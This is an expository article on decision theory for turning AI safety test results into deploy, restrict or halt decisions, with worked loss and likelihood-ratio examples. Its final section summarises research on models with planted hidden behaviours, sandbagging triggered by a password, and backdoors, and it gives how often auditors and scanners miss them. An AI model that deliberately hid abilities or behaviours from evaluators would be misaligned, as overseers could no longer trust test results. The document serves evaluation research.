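# Decision rules that turn AI safety test results into deploy, restrict or halt choices

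## What a decision rule for safety tests consists of

AI developers test a new model before they release it. Testers write prompts that invite harmful answers, such as requests for help with a weapon, score the model's answers, and compare the scores with those of earlier versions or with a threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major laboratory now publishes such evaluations, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for their decisions. After the tests, someone has to decide whether to deploy the model, release it with restrictions, or halt the release. A decision rule is a function that assigns one of these actions to every possible test result. A developer or a regulator can write it down before the tests begin.

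Statistical decision theory studies rules for turning test results into decisions. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which set out the general theory, explains it with the example of a factory inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Checking every item would cost too much, so the inspector decides from a sample. An AI developer has a similar problem, since nobody can test every prompt that users will type.

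### Why the result alone does not settle the action

Safety test results do not by themselves determine whether to deploy, restrict or halt a model. It is often right to deploy after a clean result, restrict after a mixed one and halt after an alarming one, but the result alone does not justify the choice.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a series of steps that lead from concerns about a system to action. Questions about what could go wrong, and how badly, lead to requirements with thresholds. Test runs then produce signals such as a pass, a fail or a failure rate. These signals inform a decision to deploy the system, block it, reduce its autonomy or call in a human reviewer. The decision rule is the last step, and a failure rate does not determine what the rule should be.

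Besides test results, a decision rule needs estimates of how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a small update to a model that has been in use for a year without trouble passes the same tests as a model far more capable than any its developer has built before. The more capable model was more likely to be dangerous before the tests, and it still is. The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. It can withdraw one that runs on its own servers for a few dozen customers, but not one whose weights anyone can download. Wrongly releasing the downloadable model does more harm, so a test result good enough for the hosted model may not be good enough for it.

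Some rules used in practice consist of a single threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's deployment criterion at the time, which required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. To judge whether that threshold is sensible, one needs to know the prior likelihood that the model is dangerous, the harm each kind of wrong decision would cause, and how often a dangerous model would meet the threshold anyway.

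### The parts of the problem, with an example

The *state* is the unknown truth about the model. In the simplest case, it is either "acceptable" or "dangerous". Real danger comes in degrees, as does the proportion of defective goods in a batch, but Wald's inspector can usually name a proportion above which rejecting the batch is better, and that threshold divides all the possibilities into two groups. The *result* is what the tests show. The *action* is what the developer or regulator then does, and the *loss* measures how bad it is to take a given action in a given state.

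An example illustrates these definitions, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Its losses are as follows.

| Action | Loss if the model is acceptable | Loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 2 | 20 |
| Halt | 10 | 0 |

The units of loss are arbitrary, since multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number would change no decision. Deploying an acceptable model and halting a dangerous one both have zero loss, which is Wald's definition of a correct decision. Halting an acceptable model forgoes its benefits, a loss the table sets at 10, and deploying a dangerous model is ten times as bad. Whether the model is acceptable or dangerous, restricting it is neither the best nor the worst action, which is why restriction appeals to people who do not know which it is.

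*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) points out that losses alone are not enough to choose an action. They give each action one number per state, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each state gets. Tests help with that to the extent that dangerous and acceptable models tend to produce different results. The example uses the following probabilities.

| Result | Probability if acceptable | Probability if dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
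|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Alarm | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 carries no information. An alarm is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one, and a clean result is eight times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

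### From prior risk to posterior risk

*Prior risk* is the probability, before the test result, that the model is dangerous. *Posterior risk* is that probability after taking the result into account. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of its absence, so a risk of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The theorem then reads:

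posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the prior risk is 5% and the test result is clean, multiplying the prior odds of 1/19 by the likelihood ratio of 0.125 gives posterior odds of 1/152. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, so the posterior risk is 1/153, or about 0.65%.

The rule now chooses the action with the lowest average loss. At a posterior risk of 0.65%, deploying has an average loss of 0.0065 × 100, or about 0.65. Restricting has a loss of 2 in almost every case and 20 in the rare bad case, which averages 2.12. Halting has an average loss of 9.93. The rule therefore chooses to deploy, by a wide margin.

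With a prior risk of 30%, the same clean result gives a posterior risk of about 5.1%. Deploying then has an average loss of 5.1, compared with 2.9 for restricting, so restricting is better. The table gives the posterior risk and the action with the lowest average loss for each result at three levels of prior risk.

| Prior risk | After a clean result | After a mixed result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
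| 1% | 0.13%: deploy | 2.9%: restrict | 8.3%: restrict |
| 5% | 0.65%: deploy | 13.6%: restrict | 32.1%: halt |
| 30% | 5.1%: restrict | 56.3%: halt | 79.4%: halt |

In the top row, an alarm is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. A model that triggers it is still more than 90% likely to be acceptable, because dangerous models are so rare at that level of prior risk.

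The losses assigned to each outcome can change the action, just as the prior risk can. In the earlier example with a prior risk of 5% and a clean result, raising the loss from deploying a dangerous model from 100 to 1,000 raises the average loss of deploying from 0.65 to 6.5. The average loss of restricting stays at 2.12, so the clean result no longer justifies deployment.

When the only choice is whether to deploy, Kaur combines the prior odds and the losses into one threshold. A result justifies deployment if its likelihood ratio is below 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds), where the loss ratio is the loss from wrongly deploying divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Without the option to restrict, the example has a loss ratio of 10. At even prior odds the threshold is therefore 0.1, and a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.125, which is slightly too high to justify deployment.

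A clean result should therefore not count for much by itself. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable model half as often. A result with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a prior risk of 5% to only about 3.9%. The test in the running example is far more informative, so anyone who uses its numbers for a real test suite should first check whether they fit that suite.

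### The expected loss of one rule

The calculation so far starts from a known result and finds an action. A developer that wants to commit itself in advance has to judge the whole rule before any result exists.

With three results and three actions, there are 27 possible rules, not counting those that choose an action at random. The obvious one is the *three-tier rule*, which is to deploy on a clean result, restrict on a mixed one and halt on an alarm. A rule's *expected loss in a state* is its average loss if that state is the true one. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each result in that state by the loss there from the action the rule assigns to that result, then adding the products.

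If the model is acceptable:

0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = **0.8**

If the model is dangerous:

0.10 × 100 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 0 = 10 + 9 + 0 = **19**

Of 100 acceptable models, the rule would on average release 80 without restrictions, restrict 15 and halt 5. Of 100 dangerous models, it would on average release 10 without restrictions, restrict 45 and halt 45. The 10 dangerous models released without restrictions account for more than half of the total loss from the dangerous group.

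Wald adds the cost of testing to this average and calls the total "risk". "Expected loss" is a clearer term where "risk" already means the chance that a model is dangerous.

A rule therefore has two expected losses, one for each state, and a rule that does better than another on one loss may do worse on the other. Compared with the three-tier rule, halting whatever the tests show would lower the expected loss for a dangerous model from 19 to 0 but raise it for an acceptable model from 0.8 to 10. Weighting the two losses by the prior risk that the model is dangerous gives a single average loss. If that risk is 5%, the three-tier rule has an average loss of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.71, against 9.5 for always halting. At 30%, the averages are 6.26 and 7, so always halting is nearly as good.

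The two expected losses are worth keeping separate because combining them into one number requires the prior risk, which may be the least reliable number in the calculation. Wald thought that in many problems one could not assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where it does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. The two expected losses require no prior, so people who disagree about how dangerous new models tend to be can still agree on the 0.8 and the 19, provided they accept the two tables.

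### Where the theory comes from

The central ideas date from the 1930s. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, since they doubted that a test could show whether one particular hypothesis is true. They separated two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is that a model is acceptable, the first is a false alarm and the second a miss. They proved that, for any fixed rate of the first error, the test that makes the second as rare as possible uses a threshold on the likelihood ratio. They left the balance between the errors to the investigator, recalling Laplace's question of whether it is more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. Wald brought that balance into the theory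 by assigning a loss to every combination of decision and state, and he compared rules by their expected loss in each state. If every wrong decision has a loss of 1 and every correct one a loss of 0, these expected losses are Neyman and Pearson's error rates. A third option, besides accepting and rejecting the hypothesis, came from engineering. Neyman and Pearson had allowed that one might "remain in doubt", but Chow (1957), working on machines that recognise characters, gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine declines to name the character. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting and how the error rate varies with the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the model that weights these outcomes, though the weights were already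 in the 1957 paper. Restricting a model resembles Chow's rejection in being a middle option with its own loss, but a restricted model is still in use and can still do harm. More recently, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, object that conventional thresholds of statistical significance ignore costs and benefits, and study a choice between accepting a policy, rejecting it and collecting more evidence.

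### The steps in order

Someone who wants to build a rule for a real model would go about it roughly like this.

1. Define the states and the actions, precisely enough that two people with full knowledge of a model would put it in the same state.
2. Set a loss for every combination of action and state.
3. Estimate how often each test result occurs with dangerous models and with acceptable ones.
4. Compute the expected loss of each possible rule in each state, and drop any rule that another one matches or beats in every state and beats in at least one.
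5. Choose among the remaining rules by the prior risk or, if nobody can defend a figure for it, by a criterion that looks at the worst case.
6. Work out whether another round of testing would be worth its cost before anyone acts.
7. Ask how the developer, and perhaps the model, would behave once they knew the rule, and redo the sums if that would alter the probabilities.
8. Write the rule down before the tests run, with an action for every result, including the awkward ones.

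## Defining the three actions and costing the errors

The running example gives restricting and halting one row of losses each, but a developer can do either in several ways. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that a regulator has to specify an intervention before estimating losses, because the loss from intervening by mistake depends on the intervention. A developer that could restrict a model either by vetting its users or by keeping it in-house therefore needs a separate row of losses for each.

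### What restricting and halting can mean

The table lists common versions of the two actions and the main losses from each.

| Version | Loss if the model is acceptable | Loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict to vetted users | Everyone else goes without the model | Misuse by vetted users or through stolen accounts |
| Disable some functions | Customers cannot do work that needs them | Harm through the functions that remain |
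| Add safeguards | Filters refuse some legitimate requests | Harm from prompts that get past the filters |
| Restrict to internal use | Customers get nothing | Theft of the model, misuse by staff |
| Halt the release | Customers wait, and the developer earns nothing | Theft, and misuse by any staff who still have access |
| Halt training | Later versions also arrive late or never | Theft of the copies that already exist |

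The example's loss of 0 for halting a dangerous model assumes that halting removes the danger. Withholding a release may not do that if staff keep using the model or someone steals it. Suppose that withholding a dangerous model still left an average loss of 3. Stopping its training as well would remove that loss, but would raise the loss from 10 to 15 if the model was acceptable. Stopping training would then have the lower expected loss only above a posterior risk of 62.5%. A developer with both options should give each its own row in the table of losses.

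Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise treat starting a large training run and releasing a model as separate "go/no-go" decisions. In their scheme, a company that decides not to proceed adds safety measures and reassesses the risk, so a halt can be temporary.

Developers often combine restrictions, and the losses from a combination don't always equal the sum of the losses from each restriction. If a filter already blocks most of the misuse that unvetted users would attempt, vetting users as well prevents little further harm but still shuts out every customer who fails or skips the check. Kaivanto therefore recommends estimating the losses for each combination separately.

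### From losses to thresholds

Once each action has its two losses, the best action depends only on the posterior risk. Call that risk *p*. The average losses in the running example are:

- deploy: 100*p*
- restrict: 2(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 2 + 18*p*
- halt: 10(1 − *p*)

Deploying is better than restricting when 100*p* < 2 + 18*p*, which means the posterior risk *p* is below 2/82, or 2.4%. Restricting is better than halting when 2 + 18*p* < 10 − 10*p*, which means *p* is below 8/28, or 28.6%. The developer should therefore deploy below 2.4%, restrict from there up to 28.6%, and halt above that.

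The same steps work for any losses. Let *a* and *b* be the losses from restricting an acceptable and a dangerous model, *H* the loss from a needless halt, and *L* the loss from deploying a dangerous model. Then:

- deploy if *p* is below *a* / (*a* + *L* − *b*)
- halt if *p* is above (*H* − *a*) / (*H* − *a* + *b*)

Similar formulas are used outside AI safety testing. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, takes them from Yao's theory of three-way decisions and applies them to a robot that must execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. For a clear instruction these actions cost 0, 1 and 4, and for an unsafe one they cost 20, 2 and 0. The robot should execute if the probability that the instruction is unsafe is below 1/19 (5.3%), refuse if it is above 60%, and ask if it is in between. Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful characters in character recognition is another special case. *Classification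 with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which a machine that loses *c* by declining to answer should decline when the probability of one class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The formulas above give the same thresholds if every error costs 1 and restricting costs *c* in both states.

Setting the loss of a correct action to zero does not restrict the method. Kaivanto's formula for the best cutoff contains only differences between the losses from the wrong and right actions in the same state, so any loss common to both cancels out. For example, halting a dangerous model wastes the money spent on it, but so does every other action when the model is dangerous.

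The thresholds depend on how much harm a dangerous model does and on the share of that harm that restriction prevents. The table shows how they change when the losses in the dangerous state vary and those in the acceptable state stay at 2 and 10.

| Loss from deploying a dangerous model | Loss from restricting it | Deploy below | Halt above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2.4% | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.25% | 3.8% |
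| 1,000 | 20 | 0.20% | 28.6% |

In the middle row, both losses are ten times as high, and both thresholds fall to roughly a tenth. At a prior risk of 30%, even a clean result leaves a posterior risk of 5.1%, so the developer should halt regardless of the test results and has no reason to run the tests. In the bottom row, the model is ten times as harmful when deployed, but restriction works as well as before. The developer should deploy less often, restrict more often and halt exactly as often as in the original example. Derner finds the same pattern with the robot, which asks more questions but refuses no more often when the loss from executing an unsafe instruction rises.

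A single "dangerous" state can also hide differences between kinds of danger. Derner's robot should refuse both unsafe and impossible instructions, but executing an unsafe one carries a loss of 20, while attempting an impossible one carries a loss of 3. Derner keeps these as separate states, and the rule for executing gives the probability that an instruction is unsafe nine times the weight of the probability that it is impossible. A developer could likewise use separate states for models that help with petty fraud and models that help with biological weapons, and still choose the action with the lowest average loss.

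### When a restricted release is worth having

Some restrictions are never the best action at any posterior risk. For restriction to be best somewhere, the point at which it becomes better than deploying must come before the point at which halting becomes better still. In odds, those two points are *a*/(*L* − *b*) and (*H* − *a*)/*b*, so the condition is:

*a* / (*L* − *b*) < (*H* − *a*) / *b*

Multiplying out gives *ab* < *HL* − *bH* − *aL* + *ab*. The two *ab* terms cancel, and dividing the rest by *HL* leaves:

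*a*/*H* + *b*/*L* < 1

The first fraction is the benefit that restriction gives up, as a share of the benefit that a needless halt gives up. The second is the share of the harm that restriction fails to prevent. Restriction is worthwhile only if the share of harm it prevents is larger than the share of benefit it gives up, which means the two fractions must sum to less than 1. In the running example, restriction gives up a fifth of the benefit and fails to prevent a fifth of the harm, so the sum is 0.4, well below 1.

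Now suppose that restriction has losses of 6 and 50 instead. It gives up 60% of the benefit and leaves 50% of the harm, so the sum is 1.1. A developer could do better in both states by deploying with probability 0.45 and halting otherwise. If the model is acceptable, this random choice loses 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 on average, compared with 6 for restriction. If the model is dangerous, it loses 0.45 × 100 = 45 on average, compared with 50.

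No developer needs to run such a lottery, because its average loss always lies between those of deploying and halting. At any posterior risk, at least one of those two does as well as the lottery and therefore better than this restriction. A restriction that drives away most customers and leaves half the danger in place is thus a mistake at every level of risk, though it may look like a sensible compromise. At a posterior risk of 9.1%, for example, deploying and halting both have an average loss of 9.1, while this restriction has one of 10. The original restriction, with losses of 2 and 20, has an average loss of 3.6 at the same point.

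A restriction that passes the test may still be the wrong choice for a particular model. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) costed three ways of checking X-ray images of welds: a human inspector at £350 an image, a fully automatic classifier, and a hybrid that sends the classifier's more serious findings to the inspector. The cheapest option depended on the proportion of sound welds. If every defect was a crack, the hybrid was preferable only when more than 87.2% of welds had no defect.

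### Estimating the harm

The loss *L* is the average harm from deploying a dangerous model, which can be far smaller than the worst harm such a model could do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic impact of an engineered pandemic at $120 trillion. It assumes that 25% to 35% of the world's 8 billion people would die, values each death at $50,000, and takes the midpoint. If deploying a dangerous model created a one in 10,000 chance of such a pandemic, the pandemic would add $12 billion to *L*. Valuing each death at $1 million instead would raise both figures twentyfold. The same work puts the impact of a conflict between the United States and China at $5.5 trillion, the average of two existing estimates, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which include lost trade but not the direct costs of fighting.

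A harm model breaks the average into parts that are easier to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. It does this for attackers with and without help from AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

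Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model on the developer's servers, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the weights. Their central figures imply that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, so exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

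The exposure factor equals *b*/*L* if *L* is the loss from public release. A restriction that cut exposure to 1.5% would therefore be worth having unless it also gave up more than 98.5% of the benefit. Nobody has shown that vetting achieves such a cut. Anterola and colleagues offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would need to measure how often identity checks let the wrong people in and how often users get around monitoring. The inputs are also their own illustrative guesses. Their conclusion that damage from public access would exceed $1 billion holds across the range of damage estimates, but their conclusion about vetted access does not. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to give a figure.

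Experts can supply the missing inputs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which gives an expected annual economic damage. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again (a Delphi study). To get more estimates, the researchers also asked language models to play the part of experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to get a distribution of total damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage.

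The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models gave lower totals than the humans, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. That seems right, because *L* depends directly on the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

Experts can also estimate harm with and without restrictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covered two scenarios: business as usual and a world with "pragmatic mitigations". One expert thought that dangerous AI capabilities would cause at least 100 deaths even with the mitigations. If the mitigations match the restriction a developer is considering, the ratio of the harm estimates for the two scenarios estimates *b*/*L*.

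All the losses in the table must be in the same unit. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) propose a score for biological misuse that they intend as an analogue of expected casualties per incident. To compare it with lost revenue, a developer would have to assign a monetary value to casualties or measure the model's benefits in lives.

### Estimating what caution costs

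None of these estimates includes the loss from a needless halt, although the thresholds depend on *H* as much as on *L*. The loss from a temporary halt is roughly the benefit the model would have brought each month times the number of months, plus any permanent losses, such as customers who have signed with a competitor.

If the loss of 10 in the running example stands for a ten-month halt, a two-month halt would lose 2, and restricting the model for the same two months would lose 0.4. If a dangerous model could do all its damage within those two months, *L* and *b* stay at 100 and 20, and the thresholds fall to 0.5% and 7.4%. Short delays lose little, so they are worth accepting at lower levels of risk. The developer must estimate the losses from all three actions over the same period, because comparing a two-month halt with ten months of restriction would make restriction look useless.

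Halting can also cause harm. Kaivanto's example is the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Halting an AI release might similarly lead customers to use a rival's less careful release. Such side effects raise the loss from halting in both states, so halting becomes the best action only at a higher posterior risk.

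Many benefits have no market price. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, describe three ways to set the losses when Amazon decides whether to launch or roll back changes to its supply chain. Managers can say how much of one thing they would give up for another, but they may disagree. Analysts can infer the trade-offs from past decisions, but those decisions may be inconsistent, and any past mistakes carry over. Analysts can also model, for instance, how much revenue faster delivery brings in, but they often cannot check the prediction.

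Working backwards from decisions is also a good way to check stated losses. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that recover the losses of a middle option from the two thresholds around it. Suppose a safety committee accepts the example's losses of 10 for a needless halt and 100 for deploying a dangerous model, and says it would deploy below a posterior risk of 1% and halt above 10%. Solving the two threshold formulas gives a loss of 0.11 for restricting a safe model (*a*) and 89 for restricting a dangerous one (*b*). The committee is acting as if restriction caused almost no loss when the model is safe and prevented only 11% of the harm when it is dangerous. If its members believe restriction prevents more harm than that, their thresholds do not fit their losses.

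### Ranges instead of single figures

An expert who cannot give a single figure for a loss can usually give a range. For a given posterior risk, the average loss of an action depends only on the mean of that range, but the mean may be far from the typical value. In the weld study, Di Francesco and colleagues assume that about three quarters of failures are minor ones costing around £50,000 and the rest are major ones costing £240,000 on average. The mean is £97,500, almost twice the cost of a typical failure. An expert asked for "the likely cost" may well answer £50,000.

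A range may be enough to settle the decision. The next table assumes that the prior risk is 5%, the losses in the acceptable state are still 2 and 10, and restriction always leaves a fifth of the harm.

| Result | Deploy if *L* is below | Restrict if *L* is between | Halt if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 380 | 380 and 6,080 | 6,080 |
| Mixed | 16 | 16 and 253 | 253 |
| Alarm | 5 | 5 and 84 | 84 |

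If *L* is anywhere between 400 and 6,000, the developer should restrict after a clean result and halt after either of the others, so an expert doesn't need to estimate *L* more precisely than that. The three-tier rule is best if *L* is between 84 and 253, and the original figure of 100 is near the bottom of that range.

Ng and Imbens map their decisions in a similar way. In one of their experiments, rolling back the change was best under every reasonable trade-off, so the managers had no reason to disagree about the decision. In another, the best choice depended on how much Amazon was willing to invest for a better customer experience. Derner says that the robot's losses express a preference and are not estimates, and repeats the analysis with ten other sets of losses. This takes little extra work because changing the losses does not change the probabilities.

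### Losses that nobody can list

Kaivanto concludes that nobody can identify the losses from wrongly allowing or wrongly blocking a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots. An engineer can say what a missed crack in a weld would cost, but nobody can list everything that ordinary customers, careless users and criminals will do with a general-purpose model.

A developer can rule out deployment without a complete list of harms if the harms it can estimate are very large compared with any plausible benefit. Those harms add up to a minimum for *L*, and unlisted harms would only raise it. The known harms must be that large because benefits are just as hard to list, and unlisted benefits would weaken the case against deployment.

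Restriction also shortens the list of things that might go wrong. A developer that offers a model only to fifty hospitals for summarising patient records can predict the possible failures fairly well. Kaivanto accepts the method for particular applications of this kind, so the objection is strongest against a release to the general public. For such a release, the objection does rule out precise thresholds, as the lack of evidence on biological weapons suggests. But the developer still has to assume something about *L*. If it deploys after a clean result at a prior risk of 5%, it is acting as if *L* were below 380, even if it has never written down a number.

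### Losses without limit

Some people think that no benefit could justify any risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. Kaivanto calls such commitments protected values, which their holders will not trade against anything else, and treats them as infinite losses. As *L* and *b* grow without limit, both thresholds fall to zero. A test result can reduce the posterior risk to zero only if a dangerous model could never produce it, and no real test can guarantee that. Every release is then unacceptable, however good the results. If other people place an unlimited value on the benefits of AI, *H* is also infinite, and the formulas no longer give an answer.

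Kaivanto replies that losses must stay finite for decisions to be consistent with standard decision theory. That will not persuade someone who cares more about the protected value than about the theory. Practice in other industries is a better argument. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow a probability of up to one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million a year for each plant. Both limits are very strict but above zero. Similarly, someone who would rather deploy a model than halt it at a posterior risk of one in a million is treating *L* as at most about a million times *H*, and therefore as finite.

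People who refuse to assign a loss to catastrophe can set a maximum probability for it, rule out every action that exceeds the maximum, and choose among the remaining actions by average loss. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds, but they want them to inform decisions, not settle them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Ng and Imbens get a similar effect by giving one measure so much weight that a bad result on it almost always blocks a launch. Somebody still has to choose the maximum or the weight, but people who cannot agree on the loss from a catastrophe may be able to agree on how small its probability should be.

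### Whose losses count

The losses in the table could be society's or the developer's. Koessler and colleagues count harm to individuals and society but leave out risks to the company, such as legal costs and damage to its reputation. A developer that makes the decision for itself may care mostly about its own losses.

If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model but the whole loss from holding back an acceptable one, its losses in the dangerous state are 10 for deploying and 2 for restricting. Its threshold for restricting rises from 2.4% to 20%, and its threshold for halting rises from 28.6% to 80%. The highest posterior risk in the running example is 79.4%, after an alarm at a prior risk of 30%, so this developer would not halt at any of the three prior risks.

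The developer will not always be too willing to release a new model, because customers and the public often receive much of the benefit. If the developer bore a tenth of the harm and also received only a tenth of the benefit, all its losses would shrink in the same proportion, and its thresholds would match society's.

Liability can narrow the gap by making the developer pay for the harm its models do. If it paid for all of the harm and received all of the benefit, it would have the same losses as society. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer's assets cover harm of up to 40, and a restricted model would do harm of 20, its losses in the dangerous state are 40 without restrictions and 20 with them. It would halt when the probability of danger is above 28.6%, as society would want, but it would deploy without restrictions up to 9.1% instead of 2.4%. Liability limited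 by the developer's assets therefore gives it too little incentive to restrict the model, and has the least effect on the largest harms.

Regulators could instead set the losses or the thresholds themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kaivanto warns that opposing interest groups will fight over the figures. But if regulators publish the losses they use, each group can identify the figure it disputes and work out whether changing it would change the decision.

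## Measuring how often the tests miss danger or raise false alarms

The running example uses made-up probabilities that a model gets a clean test result, 10% if it is dangerous and 80% if it is acceptable. For real tests, the developer has to estimate both probabilities, or at least put limits on them, before it can compare decision rules.

### Reference models

Developers can measure both error rates directly by running the tests on models they already know to be dangerous or acceptable, then counting how many dangerous models pass and how many acceptable ones fail. Researchers usually make the dangerous models by training a flaw or a hidden ability into an ordinary model. Kaur calls these models positive controls and writes that laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

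A handful of reference models gives only a rough estimate. If 2 out of 20 dangerous models get a clean result, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If the other results split evenly between mixed and alarm, the three-tier rule's expected loss for a dangerous model could range from about 11 to 39 across that interval, compared with 19 in the example.

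The prior risk determines whether this interval is narrow enough. Suppose that acceptable models get a clean result 80% of the time. At a prior risk of 5%, a clean result justifies deployment if fewer than 38% of dangerous models get one, and the whole interval is below that limit. At a prior risk of 30%, the limit drops to 4.7%, which is inside the interval. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 4.7%, the developer would have to test 63 dangerous reference models and get no clean results.

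### How often auditors find planted flaws

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent set of such models, all built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two others to train the models not to admit to it, which gave 56 models, one for each combination. In each run, an AI agent questioned a model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

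The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. That rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. The agent still missed the flaw in 42% of runs with that tool.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate, which a developer needs to interpret a clean audit. Suppose an audit misses 42% of dangerous models and clears every acceptable one. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and lowers a prior risk of 5% to 2.2%, so the developer in the running example should deploy. If the audit clears only 80% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.525 and the risk falls only to 2.7%, so the developer should restrict.

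*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both missed dangers and false alarms. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were acceptable, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two models hiding their abilities. It flagged one of them, along with all three acceptable models, and concluded that only the one it had missed was fit to deploy. In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught the model they had missed, but they no longer flagged the one they had caught earlier, and they still flagged two of the three acceptable models.

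Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors, which they say is too few to estimate detection rates. In the first phase, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would make it evidence that a model was acceptable, but that figure is too unreliable to use. The experiment does show that skilled auditors can raise many false alarms, which AuditBench could not have shown.

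Detection rates are higher for some narrower flaws, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The miss rate is 12%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 26%. A clean scan has a likelihood ratio of about 0.12, almost the same as a clean result in the running example. The strength of an alarm is harder to estimate, because zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 20.6%. At that rate, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.

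### When reference models mislead

An error rate measured on one kind of flaw may not hold for another. Microsoft warns that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss other types of backdoor. The scanner relies on models with backdoors leaking some of the data used to plant the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a trial of that idea on a model whose backdoor responds to people who write obsessively about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The trial did not use Microsoft's full scanner, but its result is a good reason not to apply the 12% miss rate to every kind of backdoor.

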